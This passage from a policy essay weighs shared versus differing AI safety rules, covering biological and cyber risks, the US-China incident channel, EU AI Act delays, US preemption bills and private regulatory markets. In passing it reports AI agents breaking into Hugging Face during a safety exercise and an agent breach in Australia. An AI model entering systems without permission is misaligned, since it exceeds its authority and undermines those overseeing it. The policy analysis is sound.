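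The attacker would still need materials, equipment and some practical skill, so a faulty rule on models would be only one of several things that had to go wrong. These requirements reduce the risk but don't confine it to the jurisdiction with the faulty rule.

Vaccines and treatments differ from model safeguards because one country's success can protect many others. So governments have good reason to agree on a minimum safeguard for models and to fund competing approaches to vaccines and treatments. If they invest only in vaccines and treatments, as Barrett would expect, the countries with the weakest model safeguards can still put others at risk.

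### Stolen and published weights

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so a strict security law in one country does little if an equally capable model is poorly guarded in another. If one developer is well ahead of the rest, though, only its own security matters until others catch up.

Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, raises the same problem as theft, because a release in one country makes the model available in all of them. A common rule is needed more for open release, since developers already want to prevent theft but may gain users and influence by publishing.

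It is unclear which models are dangerous enough to need a common rule on release. Publishing a model that helps nobody cause serious harm doesn't create a weakest-link risk, and a worldwide restriction would take it away from people who could use it. A common minimum should therefore cover specific dangerous capabilities and leave other releases to each country. Even that would be hard to negotiate. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and the rule would restrict some of those releases.

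### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks involve all three kinds of protection. The number of attacks depends partly on the sum of developers' efforts to stop criminals from using their models. A network's security can depend on the one machine that nobody updated. A fix for a software flaw is a best-shot good, because one programmer can write it and everyone can install it.

Barrett describes how a country that cuts its pollution can push polluting production abroad, which undoes part of the benefit. Criminals can switch AI models much more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory. If one country tightens its rules, they can use a model from another, and the total risk hardly changes. The easier it is to switch, the more the risk resembles a weakest-link problem.

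Governments could sensibly agree on minimum controls for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, while hospitals, banks and power companies use different defences. If these organisations all relied on the same AI system for security, one flaw could expose all of them. Whether the minimum controls are worthwhile depends on how much more attackers can do with the strongest models than with freely available ones. That difference changes with almost every model release, so it is also unclear whether cyberattacks need a common rule.

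### Discrimination and harm to children

A country can prevent most AI discrimination on its own. If Arden requires employers to check their hiring tools for bias, applicants in Arden benefit even if Brill has no such law. A mistake in Arden's rule mostly harms people in Arden, who can vote to change it. Equality laws and the groups that face discrimination also differ between countries, so a single test for bias could work badly in many of them.

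A popular hiring tool can spread the same bias to many countries, but discrimination is not a weakest-link problem, because each country can still stop its own employers from using the tool.

Chatbots that harm children, for instance by encouraging self-harm or talking to them about sex, are mostly a local risk. A country can require age checks, parental controls or safer answers for users within its borders. Countries that choose different measures can provide evidence on which works best.

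Letting countries set different rules is somewhat more doubtful for children's use of chatbots than for discrimination, because a teenager can get around a national block or download an unrestricted model, whereas an employer is easy to find and fine. A common minimum, such as a duty to cooperate with foreign regulators, might help against services that ignore national law. It wouldn't have to set the age at which a child may use a chatbot.

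### The search for better safety tests

Finding a better test for dangerous capabilities is a best-shot problem, because once one laboratory finds a reliable test, others can use it. It is therefore better for five laboratories to try different ideas than for all five to try the most fashionable one. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) similarly warns that too much sharing between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could create a research "monoculture". She adds that a strategy may be harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

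Diversity helps here only if the institutes tell each other what they find. Thurnherr thinks they can safely share their testing standards, their definitions of an incident and some of their software. She is more cautious about detailed test methods, because the techniques that draw out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. Pre-release test results are even more sensitive, because if they leaked, an institute could lose the trust of the company that gave it access.

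Free-riding is also worst for best-shot goods, so governments acting on their own could produce too few tests. Barrett notes that a country will often pay for a discovery alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as the United States did with the polio vaccine. The United States, China or Britain might fund tests for the same reason. But research on diseases that don't affect rich countries gets far less money, and tests for languages and problems outside those countries could be underfunded too.

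Countries should try different ways of finding good tests, but all of them should require developers to test for the gravest risks. If one country with a capable developer ignores a good test for biological risk, everyone remains exposed.

| Risk | What protection mostly depends on | Best arrangement | How doubtful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The least careful developer of a capable system | Common floor | Doubtful: others may be able to contain it |
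| Help with biological weapons | The least careful developer | Common floor, varied medical defences | Fairly clear |
| Stolen weights | The least protected copy | Common floor for dangerous models | Fairly clear, once several developers have similar models |
| Open release | The most permissive release | Common floor for dangerous models | Doubtful: hard to say which models qualify |
| Cyberattack | A mixture of all three | Common floor for the strongest models, varied defences | Doubtful |
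| Discrimination | Each country's own rule | Different rules | Fairly clear |
| Chatbot harm to minors | Mostly each country's own rule | Different rules | Somewhat doubtful: children can reach foreign models |
| Better safety tests | The best single discovery | Varied research, shared results | Fairly clear |

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China produce most notable models, so any common minimum standard for frontier models would have to include them. In September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about AI risks, but neither promised to restrict a model.

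After President Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and had agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

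A list of reportable AI incidents could leave out the new kind of accident that other countries most need to hear about. International health rules had this gap when SARS broke out in China, because they required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Barrett recounts that the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret without breaking those rules, and that the disease spread around the world within weeks.

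Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian breach had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's. The channel has only two members, so it wouldn't oblige either of them to warn Australia.

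The channel could still lead to a common floor for incident reporting. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. If both built such systems and agreed on a threshold for notifying each other, they would have a shared minimum without an AI safety treaty. American state laws wouldn't be enough, because they might not treat an agent breaking into a database as a loss of control if nobody was hurt.

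A common minimum standard for testing or containment is further away, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are largely the risks for which a common minimum is most useful. In November he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Such an exchange could help both countries write better rules, but it wouldn't commit either to adopting any.

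The closest thing to a common rule so far concerns weapons. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both countries would be accepting the same minimum, but it wouldn't affect how companies build or release their models. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

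According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and would not allow it. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, so the two governments also disagree about who should write a common rule. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

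One advantage of an agreement between two countries over a worldwide treaty is that each country can credibly threaten to retaliate if the other breaks it. Barrett gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If either country started polluting again, the other would have good reason to do the same, and that threat can hold the agreement together. In a treaty among many countries, those that keep their promises may only hurt themselves by retaliating, so the threat is less credible.

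Canada can measure pollution in a shared lake, but China and the United States can't easily tell whether each other's developers have skipped a safety test. A minimum testing standard would need some way to check compliance, which the incident channel, as announced, doesn't provide.

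## What have Europe's and America's attempts at a single rulebook shown?

So far, the clearest drawback of a single rulebook has been delay. The European Union adopted one AI law for all its members, then postponed many of the law's requirements because the technical standards behind them weren't ready. In the United States, Congress has argued since 2025 over whether to override state AI laws and has passed nothing. Neither case has shown yet whether one mistaken common rule does more damage than many differing rules, because most of the common rules haven't been in force long enough to fail.

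### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without each writing its own version. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere.

According to its first recital, an introductory passage, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. If Arden were a member, it couldn't demand an extra audit of a hiring tool that already met the act's requirements. The act therefore sets both minimum and maximum requirements for the systems it covers.

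Member states can still give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, and restrict live facial recognition by the police more tightly than the act does. National security is outside the act's scope. A country might also argue that the act doesn't cover a particular subject, such as a minimum age for using chatbots. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't binding, so the EU's courts would have to settle where the limit lies.

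### Why the standards came late

Many of the act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The act sets general requirements for these systems. For example, it requires them to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify how accurate that is or how to measure it. Legislators left those details to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that write European technical standards.

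The standards are voluntary, but they have legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough.

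CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, which couldn't finish before the duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who has written about the process, attributes the delay partly to the number and complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and limited resources. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and it had to reach consensus. Some of the act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee had to start from scratch on those. In a later post, Smith describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

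In October 2025 the two organisations adopted a faster procedure. If the national members approved a draft at the first consultation, there would be no formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

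A key standard, on how companies manage the quality of their AI systems, was among the first to go through this process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12, 2026, three weeks before companies had been due to comply with the law it explains.

By then the EU had decided to postpone the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They begin on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

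### Bottleneck, retreat or prudence

One committee's difficulties with the standards delayed the same duties in 27 countries. For stand-alone systems, the delay was 16 months, which adds up to 36 country-years without those duties across the 27 countries. If a member state tried to fill the gap with its own rules for high-risk systems, the act's limit on national restrictions would probably prevent it, although the state could still pass rules to protect workers.

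The delay will still have some effect after it ends. Under the act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, so a later start lets more systems qualify.

However, separate national rules might not have been ready any sooner, because each country would have faced the same unanswered technical questions with fewer experts. Still, with separate rules, one country might have finished early and let the others copy it, whereas the EU had to wait for a single committee.

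The EU's rules for general-purpose models suggest that who wrote the rules mattered more than whether they were uniform. These rules also apply in all 27 countries, but the duties began in August 2025 as planned. Independent experts drafted the accompanying Code of Practice in under a year, outside CEN and CENELEC. The code was easier to write because it covers far fewer companies, but it still shows that Europe could produce common guidance on time.

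Competitive pressure may also have contributed to the delay. The Omnibus's official purpose includes "simplification", and lawmakers could have started the duties as soon as the standards were ready instead of setting dates up to two years later. But fixed dates also mean that further delays to the standards won't automatically delay the law again, and the Omnibus made parts of the act stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new categories of banned AI and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. There is no clear case of a developer threatening to leave and the EU postponing the duties in response.

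Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU delayed the requirements so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. That is a good reason for some delay, since companies and regulators in different countries might otherwise have interpreted "appropriately accurate" differently. But the act never made its duties conditional on the standards, so the EU could have let the duties begin on time and accepted some confusion while companies justified their own methods.

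Most plausibly, the bottleneck delayed the standards, and lawmakers then chose certainty for companies over earlier protection for the public. Whether that choice was wise depends on how much harm the duties would have prevented in their first 16 months, which nobody has measured.

Europe's experience is less discouraging about lock-in. In an earlier example, 27 governments that all had to accept an amendment took about 17 years on average. The EU amended its AI rules in less than a year, from the autumn of 2025 to July 2026, partly because it doesn't need unanimity for this kind of law. That includes time lost in the spring to a dispute over products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A postponement may be easier to agree on than a stricter duty, but the same law also added new bans.

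### From a ten-year bar to an executive order

The first American attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that offered no federal safety rules in exchange. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025.

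The idea of preempting state AI laws came back within months. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recalls that President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language that month to stop states from enforcing AI laws. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

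On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which ordered the creation of the Justice Department task force mentioned earlier. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

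An executive order can't cancel a state law, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that, as Alan Butler of EPIC pointed out the same month. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried a different legal theory, seeking comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such power either. By late November, no court had settled the question.

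### Utah's HB 286

The federal government influenced a state without needing legal power. HB 286 was a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican on the Washington panel, who used to work at Google. It used the same compute threshold as California's law and put its heaviest duties on developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children might foreseeably access, they would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

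According to Broadband Breakfast, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate on February 12, 2026, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, although the legislature might have rejected it anyway.

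Utah's case weakens the argument that states can experiment freely until Congress acts. Other states would have learned little from the failed bill's safety plans and incident reports, which resembled California's. The child protection plan was more distinctive, and another state could have learned from it whether such plans changed how chatbots treat children.

Despite the dispute, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate in June, beating a sitting senator with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

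### What Congress has offered in exchange

The table shows how the federal proposals changed.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bar, struck in July 2025 | Enforcement of their AI laws | Nothing new |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that "impose undue burdens" | Mainly protect children and consumers |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Publish risk plans, report incidents, submit to audits |
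| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer duties in three subjects, with no end date | Much the same, with federal power to halt a dangerous model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, with more reporting and audits |

The White House framework of March 20 would have let states keep general consumer and child protection laws, zoning laws, and rules for their own use of AI. But states would have lost their laws on frontier models without getting a specialised federal regulator in return. Lennett notes that the framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards.

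On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It would therefore have ended existing laws as well as blocking new ones, which goes further than the "freeze" often mentioned in descriptions of it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the existing laws affected could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

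States would have kept their power over what happens once a model is deployed, but the boundary between deployment and development isn't clear. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm looks like a rule about deployment, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue in court that the state is regulating development.

The draft split people who want strong safety rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also describes how attitudes in Washington had shifted since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

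That shift helps to explain why the federal offers became more demanding. State laws probably helped too, because industry wanted Congress to remove them and legislators could ask for safety duties in exchange. If so, different state rules made a stricter national rule more likely, even though few states had results to show. This argument for diversity doesn't depend on anyone learning from experiments.

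### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, takes a narrower approach. Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and reporting of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as those the bill is meant to displace.

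States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies. HB 286's child protection plans would probably survive, but not its safety plans or incident reports. California could probably also keep SB 53's whistleblower protections, since they aren't among the three subjects.

The federal duties would in some ways be stricter than those they replace. Illinois's auditors only check compliance, but under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. A federal regulator would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could help enforce the disclosure and audit duties.

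But the U.S. House text has at least two gaps, the first of which is in timing. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and get an audit. Section 9, which bars state laws, has no start date, so it would apparently take effect at once. For up to a year, California might be unable to penalise a developer for breaking its safety framework, and the federal duty to have one would not yet apply. This would repeat Europe's problem, in which a common law limits local rules before its own duties apply.

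The second gap concerns smaller developers. The federal reporting duty covers only companies above the act's compute threshold, but section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. So a state apparently couldn't require a company below the threshold to report a safety incident, even though federal law wouldn't either. This gap will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

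The phrase "new" obligations is also open to dispute, since it could mean any that go beyond federal law or only those that states adopt after the bill passes. The sponsors' summary supports the broader meaning because it names existing laws, but courts would ultimately decide.

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of the revised bill, which turns section 9(b) into a floor, but she hasn't released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

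Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the chances of a floor. But they will hold only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to advance. Trump can also veto what passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. At the Washington panel on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

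### Industry's case for one rulebook

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The estimate therefore depends on three of CCIA's own assumptions: that state laws slow adoption considerably, that faster adoption makes the economy more productive, and that the government collects a share of the gain. If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act, which would displace far fewer laws. Because the estimate measures only money, it can't show whether people would be safer.

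Industry has a better argument about safety. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the panel that some states require companies to check users' ages while also restricting the personal information they can collect or keep for those checks. A company subject to both rules may check ages poorly or leave the state. Schruers worries most about small companies, which can't afford to track every state's definitions.

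That argument is weaker for frontier developers, because they can afford lawyers and the three state frontier laws are already very similar. The best reason to put these companies under one rulebook is that the federal government can do things states can't easily do. It has intelligence agencies, can negotiate with China and could halt a model nationwide. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, although he wants states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

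### The states' case against it

On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year provision. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court to strike down state laws. This could happen even if Congress doesn't intend a broad ban. If a law's boundary is unclear, a developer can sue, and a state may abandon a rule because it can't afford to defend it. Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court had decided whether the act was constitutional.

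States have also acted while Congress hasn't. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is hard to dispute for frontier AI, since every binding American law specifically on frontier developers' safety practices is a state law. This is a reason to keep state laws until a federal one is working, but less of a reason to keep three near-identical laws after that.

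### Who would decide which law is more protective?

A floor requires someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. Trahan's summary leaves that open, according to Broadband Breakfast. Many state laws would differ from the federal one in kind, which makes them harder to compare than laws that differ only in degree, as when a state requires two audits and federal law requires one.

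Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report any theft of a model's weights, while a state gives them three days but covers only thefts that lead to an injury. If a judge compares the laws as a whole, either could win, because the state's deadline is shorter but the federal law covers more thefts. If the judge compares them clause by clause, the three-day deadline applies to thefts that cause injury, and the federal rule covers the rest. Comparing by clause protects people better, but companies would have to follow the strictest clause from every state, which is close to the patchwork they want to escape.

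Congress could leave the decision to the courts, which are independent but slow, and judges in different regions may disagree. A federal regulator would be quicker and could know more about AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would probably be a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. An appointee of an administration that called Utah's bill unfixable might find few state laws more protective.

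Congress could avoid most of these comparisons by letting a state law stand whenever a developer can obey both it and the federal law. In the example, a developer can report injuries within three days and everything else within 15, so nobody has to rank the two rules. Butler similarly supports settling direct disagreements through ordinary conflict preemption, in which a state law gives way only where it clashes with a federal one.

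Some conflicts would remain, because no definition of "protective" can settle in advance a disagreement about what makes people safer. For example, the FRONTIER Act lets developers remove details from published reports to protect cybersecurity or public safety. A state might forbid such removals and call its rule more protective because the public learns more. A federal official could reply that the details help attackers.

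### The cost of a three-year freeze

"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. If a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development had begun in August 2023, it would have blocked all three state frontier laws.

The models change even faster. In METR's tests, described earlier, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about four times in roughly 15 months. At half that pace, the length would grow about 28-fold during a three-year freeze. Legislators would have to know at the start of the freeze which rules would be needed for the models at its end.

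The June draft would still have let states respond to harm from models in use, but not to dangers that arise while a developer is training or testing a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a safety exercise. Requiring stronger containment for such exercises would have counted as regulating development, so a state that wanted to do this would have had to wait.

How much harm a freeze does depends on whether the federal government can act in the meantime. If a capable federal regulator can update its rules every few months, states may lose little by waiting. If it can't or won't, nobody else can tighten the rules until the freeze ends. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, which is faster than most legislatures manage. But section 9(b), as introduced, never expires. If a later administration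 neglected those reviews, states would need a new act of Congress before they could step in.

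## How can a common rule leave room for experiment?

Governments can agree on a minimum or a goal and let each country, or the auditors it licenses, decide the rest. Each way of doing this handles some of the three dangers (arbitrage, lost learning and common error) better than others. Most of these approaches are still proposals, so the evidence for them comes largely from finance and theory.

### A floor with freedom above it

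If the common rule sets only a minimum, each country can add its own requirements, such as a second audit. If an addition works, other countries can copy it, and the governments may later raise the minimum to match.

A developer can still move from a country that requires two audits to a country that requires one, but it can't avoid audits altogether. If the minimum turns out to be faulty, a country can add a better test without anyone's permission.

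A floor lets governments add requirements but not replace the ones it sets. If Brill thinks a government laboratory, rather than private auditors, should test models, it has to require both. Governments could instead write the floor as a goal and let Brill choose how to meet it, but someone would then have to judge whether Brill's method is good enough. Trahan's revised clause in the FRONTIER Act raises the same problem.

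Countries also have to use the freedom a common floor leaves them, and most of Basel's members did not. Setting a date for raising the floor might help, since Callander and Harstad found that governments can have more reason to experiment when they expect a common rule later.

### Permission to depart from the rule

Romano's procedure for banking would let a country replace part of a common rule. The country proposes an alternative and the other members review it. If they approve, the country applies it at home. The other members monitor the effects and withdraw permission if the alternative makes a global crisis more likely. Romano gives the example of a country that replaces Basel's risk weights with a simple limit on bank borrowing and a requirement to issue subordinated debt, which a failing bank repays only after its other debts. According to a lecture summary published by AIIFL, a law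 institute at the University of Hong Kong, she wanted such departures encouraged as well as permitted.

Permission for one country to depart from the common rule should be easier to get than a new rule for every country. In the earlier example of lock-in, each government had a 90% chance of accepting an amendment in a given year, so twelve governments had only a 28% chance of all accepting it. A panel of five reviewers, each 90% likely to approve a departure, would approve it by majority vote 99% of the time. Real reviewers might be harder to persuade if the departure could draw business away from their own countries. They might also trade approvals, as Basel's members traded favours over what counted as capital.

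The procedure keeps some countries on a different rule, which protects against every country making the same mistake. It also makes arbitrage harder than full independence does, because a government that wants to attract developers with a weak rule has to persuade the panel to allow it.

The weak point of Romano's proposal is the monitoring. Members can withdraw permission only if they can tell that risk has risen, but Romano cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and 31 ways to measure it. AI regulators would have at least as much trouble measuring how a different audit affects the chance of a catastrophe.

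Regulators have run experiments inside a single rulebook, though. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a randomised trial of a restriction on short sales (sales of borrowed shares). The SEC found that relaxing the restriction didn't do the harm that company managers had predicted, and changed the rule. There are too few frontier models for a similar trial to show much quickly. But AI regulators can have two auditors use different methods on the same model, an option the SEC lacked.

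### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A scheduled review requires someone to examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force unless lawmakers change it. A rule with an expiry date lapses unless they renew it. Both can limit lock-in, and Romano recommends periodic updating for international banking rules.

An expiry date can end a good rule as well as a bad one. If renewal required the votes of all twelve governments in the earlier example, a good rule would lapse 72% of the time. Any country that wanted weaker safety rules could wait for the expiry date and vote no. If seven votes were enough, a good rule would be renewed more than 99.9% of the time.

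Legislators could reduce the danger by putting an expiry date only on the parts of the rule that go out of date quickly, such as a named test or a compute threshold, and keeping the duty to get an audit in force. They would also need a fallback in case the old test expired before anyone agreed on a new one. Otherwise the law could impose duties without the standards needed to apply them, as happened in Europe.

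None of the yearly reviews in the American state laws is due yet, so nobody knows whether they will lead to timely changes. Neither reviews nor expiry dates reduce arbitrage, and lawmakers learn little from either unless someone has collected evidence by the time a decision is due.

### Private regulators that compete on methods

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments choose the goals and private companies compete to find the methods. Hadfield and Clark think legislators are too slow at turning goals into technical requirements. When legislators leave that work to industry bodies, people who don't answer to voters end up making decisions about values.

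A government would first set an outcome. It could be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. The government would then license private regulators that could show they achieve the outcome, and every company covered by the law would have to hire one. Each private regulator would choose how to check its clients. For a bank, it might build software that regularly samples transactions. The government would audit the private regulators to see whether they were still achieving the outcome.

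One private regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each. Governments could set the same goals to attract more private regulators, or set different ones and perhaps pay more for the service. They could also recognise a test that a private regulator had carried out in another country to a common standard.

A market of private regulators would let methods improve without a new law, and a regulator that found a better test could use it in every country where it operated. But arbitrage could reappear within the market, because a developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient. Common error could also return if one regulator won most of the business, because countries with different laws could then all depend on the same flawed test.

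The proposal also requires a government to measure outcomes. The government can count fraudulent transactions, but it can't wait for a company to cause a pandemic before judging the private regulator that oversaw it. For catastrophic risks, it would need another way to judge regulators, such as the planted flaws described earlier.

An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), examined four industries that already mix public and private regulation. It found hopeful lessons in medical devices and British legal services. The mixture failed badly in the other two, credit rating before the 2008 crisis and aviation, where two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The rating agencies are an uncomfortable precedent for letting private companies judge risk, because they gave high grades to subprime securities.

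Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version and at Anthropic when they wrote the latest. Both companies would be customers in such a market. That is a reason to look closely at who would pay the regulators and for what, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

### What keeps private regulators vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. AI companies see that choice, then decide whether to develop their systems safely or skip precautions to move faster.

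A government might pay regulators a *bounty* for each unsafe company they catch. It could instead pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a *vigilant incentive*.

Suppose good tools cost a regulator 1 and the government's payment is 1.2. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. Companies compete in pairs, and under the vigilant incentive a regulator keeps its payment only if it misses neither. These are the values Bova and colleagues used in several of their simulations, and they give regulators the following profits:

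| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row matters most because the regulator's choice there changes what companies do. Under a bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from skipping precautions, so it has nobody to catch and loses the 1 it invested. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to skipping precautions. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator earns 0.2 and a lax one earns nothing.

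The other rows show why the vigilant incentive doesn't always work. If companies are always safe, a lax regulator makes one point more than a careful one. Bova and colleagues found that regulators sometimes became complacent for this reason, which let unsafe behaviour return. If companies are reckless whatever the regulator does, a careful regulator loses money.

The payment also has to be large enough. If lax regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed 1, the cost of good tools. But if they catch half of unsafe companies by luck, it has to exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would no longer be enough.

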